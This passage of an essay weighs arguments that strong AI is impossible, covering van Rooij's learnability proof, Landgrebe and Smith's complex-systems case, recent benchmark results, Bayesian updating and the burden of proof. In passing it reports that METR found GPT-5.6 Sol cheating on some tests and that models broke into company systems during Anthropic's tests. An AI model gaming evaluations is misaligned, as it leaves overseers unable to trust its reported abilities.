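Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with other tasks. Nothing in the proof depends on what people are like, so it would also apply to recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks have been able to do that since 2012. The proof would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the brightness of their pixels.

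The proof does establish that some patterns are easy to produce but infeasible to learn from examples, which Guerzhoy notes has been well known since the 1980s. For example, a computer can encode a message instantly, but an outsider who sees only messages and their encoded versions may never work out the rule. The question is whether human behaviour is similarly hard to learn, or can be learned from examples as the patterns in photographs can.

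The theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy replies that it excludes far too little. It still allows a distribution in which people's sentences are random strings of letters, for example. Real behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar.

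For the same reason, the result doesn't set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, even though its conditions are generous. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's problem easier in several ways but much harder in one, by requiring a method that works on everything.

### A guest list with 100 names

A problem that is hard in general can have easy cases. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is among the hardest problems in NP. But if each condition involves only two choices, a computer can solve it quickly.

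Suppose a host is choosing from 100 possible guests. There are 2^100 possible guest lists, far too many to check one at a time. The host's friends have also made some demands:

- Ann or Bob must come.
- Ann and Cara can't both come.
- Bob will come only if Cara does.

Each demand involves two people, so one decision often forces another. If the host invites Ann, Cara has to stay home, and then Bob won't come either. That satisfies all three demands, so the host can keep these decisions and move on to the other guests. If inviting Ann had led to a contradiction, the host would have tried leaving her out. If that failed too, no guest list would work. The host never has to change earlier decisions, so 100 guests require at most 200 attempts.

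This method fails when each demand names three people. If Ann, Bob or Cara must come and Ann can't, the host still has to choose between Bob and Cara, and a wrong choice may not cause a conflict until much later. The general problem is NP-hard, but it is easy when every demand names only two people.

Engineers routinely deal with NP-hard problems, often with methods that work well on the cases they meet. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that would follow if P equalled NP. These advances do not settle the formal problem.

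So van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is an easy one. He thinks a repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely, which nobody has done, and to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn photographs quickly because their structure suits them. A method might suit human behaviour in the same way, even if a blind search would be hopeless.

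One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption, so human behaviour contains codes. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is so limited. They can do it on paper, but the procedure may become easy to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, neither a machine nor another person could predict the result, so the machine's failure wouldn't show that it lacked a human ability.

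### Children and chatbots

The first test for an impossibility argument is whether it also rules out people. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples of how people behave. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is computation, and their theorem is supposed to cover every learning method. If it applied to human behaviour, it would also apply to the method children use, and children could not grow up to act like people.

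One could answer, very plausibly, that children don't start from nothing, because evolution has given them brains that suit the task. But then human behaviour is learnable from the right starting point, and the theorem gives no reason why a machine couldn't have one, though finding it might still be extremely difficult.

Guerzhoy (2026) later made a broader version of this point in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, noting that a physical process on Earth has already produced organisms that use language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either something wildly improbable happened or P = NP. Arguments like van Rooij's rely on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which Guerzhoy describes as widely believed but unproven.

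This is less decisive than his objection to the proof, because intractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger, while evolution solved a problem of one particular size. The same point also weakens the Ingenia Theorem, since the situations people deal with are limited in size too, and the theorem doesn't specify the size at which learning becomes infeasible.

Chatbots are another awkward case. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard, which is to beat chance by a small margin. But almost every random string of letters is gibberish, so a chatbot that usually replies with a sensible sentence beats chance by an enormous margin. This can't refute the theorem, which concerns situations that keep getting longer, but it does suggest that the part of human behaviour that people write down has patterns that can be learned from examples,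 like those in a photograph, rather than hidden ones, like those in a code.

An AI also doesn't have to be human-like to be dangerous. Ingenia has to imitate people, but AlphaZero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. A machine could learn to break into computers in a similar way, by trial and error. It might fail every careful test of human-likeness, as Stockfish would at chess, and be more dangerous because it outperforms people.

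### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have a different argument. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which came out in 2022 and in a second edition in 2025, has the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. They infer from the impossibility of general AI that nobody needs to be afraid of it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument against newer objections. It goes roughly like this:

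1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To reproduce human intelligence, a computer would need an adequate model of the system that produces it.
3. That system, a human being in a natural and social environment, is a complex system.
4. Nobody can construct adequate models of complex systems.

Therefore no machine will ever have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Even a complicated mechanical clock with hundreds of parts can be a logic system. A complex system has energy constantly flowing through it, parts that affect each other in ways that depend on context, and a range of possible states that changes over time. Language is an example, since people keep inventing new words, jokes and things to talk about.

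Landgrebe and Smith say that their argument doesn't depend on the speed of computers. If the right model doesn't exist, a faster machine will only run the wrong one faster. They concede that partial models exist, and count large language models among them, but deny that anybody could model the total behaviour of such a system.

### A gamble that most players lose

The formal core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at very many cases at once:

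lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of X over time for a single case, and the right side is the average across all possible cases. Rolling a die is ergodic in this sense. One person who rolls it 6,000 times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do 6,000 people who each roll it once.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor looks attractive:

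½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

That suggests a gain of 5% per round. But a player who keeps going will win about half the rounds and lose about half, and a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore:

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

The typical player loses about 5% per round. Suppose that a large number of people each start with $100. After two rounds, a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, although three out of four have lost money. The gap then grows very quickly:

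| Rounds | Average wealth | Wealth of the typical (median) player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | about $163 | about $59 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | about $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, a few extremely lucky players pull up the average, but the typical player has almost nothing. Someone who knew only the average would give any individual player terrible advice.

### From the gamble to machine learning

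A machine-learning system looks for a function f that makes few errors on its training examples. Its average error on those examples is:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the system's answer is. Developers use this average to estimate how wrong the system will be in future. The estimate is trustworthy if future examples come from the same distribution as the past ones.

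Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic. A program that had learned to predict restaurant bookings from years of data would have been useless in April 2020, because low training error does not guarantee accuracy in a month unlike any in the data. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces.

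They are right that the guarantee fails, and developers do struggle with this. But a system can work without a guarantee, just as many people make good decisions about the future without one.

Their example also shows that a non-ergodic process can be learnable. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet the calculation above describes it completely. A player's wealth depends on earlier rounds, but the coin and the two factors stay the same. A machine could estimate them from a few hundred rounds and work out that the typical player goes broke. It could also find a way to win, such as staking only a quarter of the player's wealth each time. Each round then multiplies total wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, for a typical gain of about 0.6% per round.

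So a process can be non-ergodic in one quantity and regular in another, and a good learner looks for the regular one. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and say that the simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but their conclusion then depends on the further claim that real complex systems don't have enough regularity for a machine to use, rather than on ergodicity, and the definitions and equations don't establish that claim.

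### Universal approximation

Some defenders of strong AI reply with the universal approximation theorems. These are results from around 1990 about neural networks with a single layer of units between input and output. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε, some network g stays within that margin everywhere:

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the range

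This is like approximating a curve with many small steps, where more steps give a closer fit. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, a large enough network could represent it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. They add that the theorem covers a fixed range of inputs, whereas life keeps producing new ones, and that it assumes there is a stable function to approximate, which they dispute.

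The first answer is correct and enough to defeat the reply. A library of every possible book would contain a cure for every curable disease, but nobody could find it. Guerzhoy draws a similar lesson from these theorems. In a review of a range of arguments against language models, he found that a surprising number depend on whether a model can *learn* a skill from a feasible amount of data, even when they seem to be about something deeper. Landgrebe and Smith's argument fits this pattern fairly well. A claim about what systems can learn needs evidence about actual learning, and a theorem about what networks can represent doesn't settle it for either side.

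### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

A more ambitious reply draws on physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, since ordinary ones can't do this in the strict sense he intended. The proposal is called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle because it extends a thesis by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing about which calculations a mechanical procedure can carry out. If it is true, a computer could in principle simulate a human brain.

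Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would need the equations for the brain and the exact starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure. These are good objections to building strong AI by copying a brain particle by particle.

They also argue, much less convincingly, that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one path of one non-ergodic system and couldn't forecast an open environment. An exact simulation of an engineer's brain, connected to suitable senses, would presumably solve engineering problems as well as the engineer does. She can't forecast an open environment either, and nobody thinks she lacks general intelligence.

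In answering the principle, Landgrebe and Smith concede that a complex system may be computable once people know its equations and starting state. They claim only that people can't obtain this information. Their thesis is therefore about what people can find out, unlike the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, to which their book compares it.

### Must an engineer model a person?

The computer scientist William Rapaport pressed this point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a review of the book's first edition. He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but give evidence only for the first. For the second, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics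 was possible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and observes that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus.

His other main objection is that a machine may not need a complete model of anything. All scientific models leave things out, and people get by with very incomplete pictures of the world. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it, and that a car would only have to crash less often or less badly than they do.

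Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never demanded perfection. They say that nobody knows how to model such systems at *any* level of exactness, and that people can't explain even how a foraging parrot copes with a new situation. They also defended their interest in turbulence, which Rapaport had thought irrelevant to cognition, by pointing out that turbulence is common in the blood vessels that supply the brain.

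But the book does argue that even an approximation must fail, because its errors grow exponentially. Such errors ruin long forecasts, but they matter much less to a system that can keep observing and correcting itself. No one can predict the exact movements of turbulent air, yet an autopilot with a rough model of the aircraft and hardly any model of the air keeps an airliner level by measuring its tilt and adjusting the controls many times a second.

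The philosopher Jonathan Simon found a similar problem with the idea that people "cope" with complex systems and computers can't. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructed what he took to be their reasoning:

1. Nobody can adequately model certain complex systems by computation.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only by adequately modelling some of them.

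Therefore brains are not computers.

Simon objects that "cope" changes its meaning. If it means doing as well as somebody with an adequate model would, people don't cope. If it means something less demanding, coping doesn't require an adequate model, and a computer might cope too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument was flawed but denied that it was theirs.

They do say that the brain can respond appropriately to a non-ergodic world "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. In their view, the brain can do this because it is a complex system, while anything people engineer is a logic system. Here they try to pass the first test by naming something that brains have and machines supposedly lack. But they don't explain why only a complex system could respond well to novelty, and they overstate what brains do. People come to new situations with years of experience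 and a brain that evolution shaped over a very long time, which are both a kind of preparation from a finite past.

Evolution also casts doubt on the premise that builders need a model of what they are building, since it produced human intelligence without a model of anything. Machine learning resembles evolution in that developers write down a training procedure, not a theory of the skill they want, and often can't explain how the finished system works. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that the trained network is itself a mathematical model. But then people can obtain models without understanding the thing being modelled, and finding out how good those models can get requires experiments.

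Experience so far has counted against their more specific claims. In 2022 they wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network that could respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. By July 2023 Rapaport had written that ChatGPT arguably did this, though he didn't think it understood what it was saying. The number of possible conversations is astronomical, as they have stressed, but a network doesn't have to see each one because conversations have so much in common.

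In 2026 they predicted that machines would be unable to cope with text sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since nearly every long question that chatbots answer is a sequence nobody has written before. They presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper way, which would be a real test if they specified in advance what counts as new. They also cite audits that found flaws in popular AI benchmarks, but acknowledge that a bad test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing.

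### What "narrow" covers for Landgrebe and Smith

Even a sound version of their argument might not remove the danger. One of their examples of machine failure is a program that misses a pun or responds to an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport remarks that a system with such failings "might still 'rule the world'". Simon argues that a limit on how well computers can cope wouldn't stop some from outperforming people at many tasks that matter for gaining power. Landgrebe and Smith answer that seeking power requires a will, which they think no computer can have. But whoever owns a machine without a will can still use it for their own ends.

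Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "narrow" makes the conclusion even less reassuring. They have classed ChatGPT as narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts about what is in its training data. That data includes most of what people have published about chemistry, computer security and persuasion. By this standard, the models that broke into real companies' systems during Anthropic's tests would presumably be narrow too. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever build what they call general intelligence, every system that has worried people so far would still exist.

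## What failures, stalls and test scores show

None of these proofs rules out strong AI, but experience might still count against it. Inventors spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped looking at their designs, long before physicists worked out the laws that explain why none could work. People have been trying to build thinking machines since the 1950s. If they kept failing, it would eventually be reasonable to suspect that thinking machines are impossible too.

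### Dreyfus and the chess programs

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made fun of such predictions in his 1965 RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a well-known program. He argued that strong players sense which part of the board matters instead of counting out thousands of moves, and he doubted that anyone could write that sense down as rules.

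Two years later Dreyfus played Mac Hack, an MIT program, and lost. AI researchers treated this as a refutation. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said that computers couldn't play chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 30 years after the Mac Hack game.

A computer did beat the world chess champion, as Simon predicted, but three decades later than he expected. Dreyfus was probably right about how people play, but Deep Blue won without playing that way, by searching around 200 million positions a second.

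Machines can now do many other tasks that people said they never would. Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean call confidence in such claims a simple but critical mistake, because a generation ago people would have thought much of today's AI impossible.

The sceptics' record is less damning than it looks, though. A prediction that machines will never do something can only be settled by a machine doing it, so all the settled predictions of this kind would be wrong even if most sceptics were correct.

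The record does show that people are bad at judging which tasks require general capability. Chess seemed to require it until a machine that could only play chess beat the world champion. That result gave sceptics good reason to be humbler about the next task, but it provided very little evidence about strong AI.

### Why one failure shows so little

The claim that no machine can do X covers every machine anyone could build, but a failed attempt involves only one machine in one test, and sometimes the test setup causes the failure.

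The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for example, describes a set of puzzle games. In each game, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and clicks to use. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by acting. The foundation included a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it the first time they saw it.

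The score for a level compares h, the number of actions that a typical successful human needed, with a, the number the AI took:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Part of the reason was that the official setup didn't let the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score roughly tripled once the model could keep its reasoning and condense its older history. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The first score,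 which was surpassed within weeks, was therefore not a limit of the model, let alone of machines in general.

If one machine does X, the claim that no machine can do X is false, however many others have failed. But we have to establish that the machine really did X, which isn't always easy.

People may have done some of the work behind a high score, for instance. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues greatly raised scores without changing the models. Their software made a model write down each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. The foundation warns that such software may contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. In one of the foundation's own tests, special software raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

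METR (2026), a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the group's tests. The model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider either number robust.

No single task can test for strong AI, so only a machine that plainly has general capability could refute the claim that strong AI is impossible. Results on individual tasks can only make the claim more or less likely.

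### How far a result should shift the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if strong AI is impossible ÷ chance of it if strong AI is possible)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a result has a 10% chance under the impossibility view and a 60% chance under its rival. If the result happens, the odds move sixfold towards the rival. Someone who was 80% sure that strong AI is impossible would go from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 4 to 6, so they should now be only 40% sure.

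If the result doesn't happen, the ratio is 90% to 40%, so the odds of impossibility rise by a factor of 2.25. The same person should now be 90% sure of it.

| Confidence in impossibility beforehand | If the result happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 80% | 40% | 90% |
| 50% | 14% | 69% |

The failure counts for less here because the rival view already gave it a 40% chance.

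The 10% is hard to estimate because sceptics rarely say in advance how likely they think a particular score is. If their theory fits a high score and a low one equally well, the score is no evidence against it.

Multiplying by six for every new score would also be a mistake, because a model that does well on one reasoning test will probably do well on the next. If, after the first success, a second success had a 50% chance under one view and a 75% chance under the other, the second success would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

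### Scores in 2025 and 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that also preserves its private reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard setup, 81.2%.

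ARC Prize had predicted that even when machines solved the games, they would need far more actions than people. But in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. But cost doesn't look like a lasting barrier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. It used an openly available model with no internet access, though Frieder built the system specifically for these contests.

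Mathematics has moved about as fast. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.)

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

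These are large changes in little more than a year, but some of the tests, like chess, may be solvable without general capability. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, was also supposed to measure general reasoning. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on it after being trained from scratch. A model that small is very unlikely to have general capability, so a fair share of the puzzles must be solvable without it.

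Neither ARC Prize nor the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, regards GPT-6 Astra's success as proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, since he had long argued that AI needed such models. But he expected it to have plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

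### The SWE-bench audit

Landgrebe and Smith reply to high scores by questioning the tests. Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers commonly quoted results on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, where the top models scored nearly 80%.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests the solutions were in their training data.

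Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers, which make it look worse. The auditors had picked problems that the model failed, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole collection. The audit shows that the scores were unreliable, but not how far off they were or whether they were too high or too low.

Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses code outside the web's public domain to make memorisation harder. Leading models scored about 23% on it at launch, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. They acknowledge that the new problems were longer and harder, which explains some of the gap.

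Memorisation affects other tests too. The ARC Prize Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 some of its earlier puzzles as plain grids of numbers. The model's reasoning used the correct colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had given it the code.

So sceptics have good reason to distrust a score on a public test. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't prove their own thesis right. They write that the audits "do not by themselves supply an empirical case against its possibility".

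### Does mathematics test the claim about open environments?

An AI can't solve an open problem from memory, because there is no solution to memorise. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 2 December Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

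Landgrebe and Smith could accept both proofs and keep their central claim, because it is about open environments, where the situation keeps changing in ways that past data don't capture. In mathematics, by contrast, the rules stay fixed, a valid proof remains valid, and a program can check every step. Success in mathematics doesn't reliably carry over even to other technical work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that the model set a record in mathematics but slightly trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at programming.

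The proofs are much harder to reconcile with their prediction that machines won't cope with text sequences absent from the training data. A proof that nobody had found before is more deeply new than an ordinary chatbot reply. People helped with both proofs, so some of the new ideas may have been theirs. Still, the proofs are good evidence that machines can deal with novelty, though only weak evidence about whether they can deal with a changing world.

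In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith described the kind of test that they thought would expose machines' limits. It would use constantly renewed data that developers had kept out of training, and it would resist attempts to optimise for it. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close, since the games used for scoring are secret and deliberately different from the public ones. GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it about five weeks before their paper appeared. They could answer that the games are still closed worlds, and ARC Prize agrees that its games have fixed mechanics and don't represent the open-endedness of real life.

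Real work is a better test of their claim. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why benchmark scores can overstate how well AI does real work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI instead of people and choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand.

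In November, Kelly Hong of Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

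This is the best recent evidence for the sceptics, and it is what Marcus predicted. But someone who thinks strong AI is possible could easily have expected the same result in 2026. If the result had a 95% chance under the impossibility view and a 70% chance under the rival view, it would shift the odds towards impossibility by a factor of only about 1.4. The freelance projects count the other way, since they come from real clients and vary a lot. How much they count is unclear, because Landgrebe and Smith haven't said what share of such projects a machine should be unable to complete.

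### A technical plateau

Sceptics could be right even if strong AI is possible, because progress could stall before reaching it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In the other two stories, extremely powerful AI arrives but doesn't destroy humanity, either because its goals prevent it from doing so or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

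The claim that AI will reach a technical plateau is in one way weaker than the claim that strong AI is impossible. Strong AI could be possible, and people could still fail to build it during the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. But a plateau also has to rule out any "extremely powerful" AI, by which they mean AI capable of threatening human survival, including systems that terrorists could use to destroy humanity. A proof that strong AI is impossible wouldn't guarantee a plateau, because a narrow biological model might be powerful enough.

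Cappelen and colleagues see three problems with the idea that AI progress will plateau before AI becomes dangerous. AI could speed up its own improvement, millions of systems at roughly human level might be dangerous enough without superintelligence, and models have so far kept improving as developers used more computing power. Defenders of the plateau answer that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues think these obstacles matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years. That seems right, though even a 50-year plateau would be very useful to anyone working on safety.

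A plateau can be hard to recognise. Scores on an old test may stop rising only because they are close to 100%, or because one method has reached its limit, as happened with the first ARC-AGI test. Between 2019 and 2024, developers made language models vastly bigger, with little effect on their scores. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, scored much higher. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that models without this ability still do poorly on it, so the limit was real but applied to only one way of building AI.

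A stall would be more convincing evidence if it lasted for years on new tests as well as old ones, while spending, computing power and the number of researchers kept growing. Several quite different methods would also have to get stuck at about the same level. A stall during a funding shortage, such as those AI research went through in the 1970s and late 1980s, would be much weaker evidence.

Even a long stall can't easily distinguish the impossible from the very difficult. Suppose that strong AI needs one more breakthrough, and that such breakthroughs come at random, once every T years on average. The chance of seeing none in t years is:

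P(no breakthrough) = exp(−t/T)

If strong AI is impossible, the chance of no breakthrough is 100%. If it is possible and T is ten years, a five-year stall still has a 61% chance of happening, so it shifts the odds towards impossibility by a factor of only 1.6. A 30-year stall would shift them by a factor of 20, which is strong evidence against an easy route to strong AI. But if the route is hard and T is 100 years, the same 30-year stall shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.35, which is hardly any evidence against it.

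A plateau in AI progress would not mean that strong AI is impossible, because the plateau could end at any time. In May 2026, progress on ARC-AGI-3 might have seemed to be stalling. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both new models, and both scores were below the best from March. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

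Current scores show no general plateau, but invention is one area where AI might stall. ARC Prize is designing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. In *TasteVal*, none of the categorized submissions contained a truly new component, though neither did the human experts' work.

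## Who has to prove what

Nobody has shown that strong AI is impossible or that a narrow system could wipe out humanity. Debates stuck like this often turn to the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses if neither proves its case. People use the phrase for three different rules, and they can easily switch between them during an argument.

### Argument, law and regulation

In an argument, whoever asserts something has to support it. If somebody says the number of stars in the galaxy is even and gives no reason, nobody has to believe it, but the lack of a reason doesn't show that the number is odd.

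A court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden of proof, so an unsure jury must acquit, even if the defendant did it. The law also sets how strong the proof must be. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases it is enough to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

Some regulations require a company to show that a product is safe before selling it. In the United States, the maker of a new drug has to show this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker of a dietary supplement generally doesn't, and the FDA has to show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from shops.

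| Setting | What the burden decides | If nobody proves anything |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Whether others should accept a claim | They suspend judgement |
| Criminal trial | Whether to punish someone | The defendant goes free |
| New drug | Whether a company may sell it | It stays off the market |
| Dietary supplement | Whether a company may sell it | It stays on the market |

People may know equally little about the drug and the supplement. The law only settles what happens to each of them in the meantime.

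### Do developers have to prove that AI is safe?

In his 2021 survey of scepticism about AI risk, Yampolskiy argues that the burden of proof is on developers, "just like with any other product or service". They would have to show that their AI is safe for as long as it operates, whatever its abilities and field of use. He also suggests an "FDA for algorithms".

Yampolskiy's position that developers must show their products are safe is reasonable for regulation, although some products, such as supplements, aren't regulated this way. But he addresses it to sceptics, and a philosopher who doubts that AI could cause extinction has no product to test. He notes that the developers are often the sceptics, but this only partly answers the objection. A company's duty to test its product isn't evidence for any claim about extinction, so safety researchers who make such claims still have to give reasons.

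The amount of proof developers would need also matters. Yampolskiy compares the task to showing that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, and says the best anyone can hope for is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". A rule requiring full proof would amount to a ban because no developer could ever provide it, while a rule requiring only a non-zero probability would let practically everything pass. Drug regulators avoid both extremes by asking for specific evidence from trials and accepting that some risk remains.

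Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, confuses the same two burdens from the other side. In *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (Skeptic, 2024), he objects to the precautionary principle, which favours guarding against serious harm before anyone has proved it. He takes the principle to mean that *sceptics* must show a threat to be harmless, and replies that it is difficult to prove a negative. But safety rules usually put the duty on whoever makes the product, and they don't demand proof that nothing could ever go wrong. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, have to pass a long list of tests, but they don't have to prove that their aircraft will never crash.

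Both sides have a stake in who bears the burden of proof. A company can sell more if its critics have to prove harm first. Yampolskiy quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who warns against abusing burden-of-proof requirements for private gain and adds that certainty about superintelligence might come too late. Yampolskiy also admits that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit if his field grew and prospered.

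### Are claims about extinction extraordinary?

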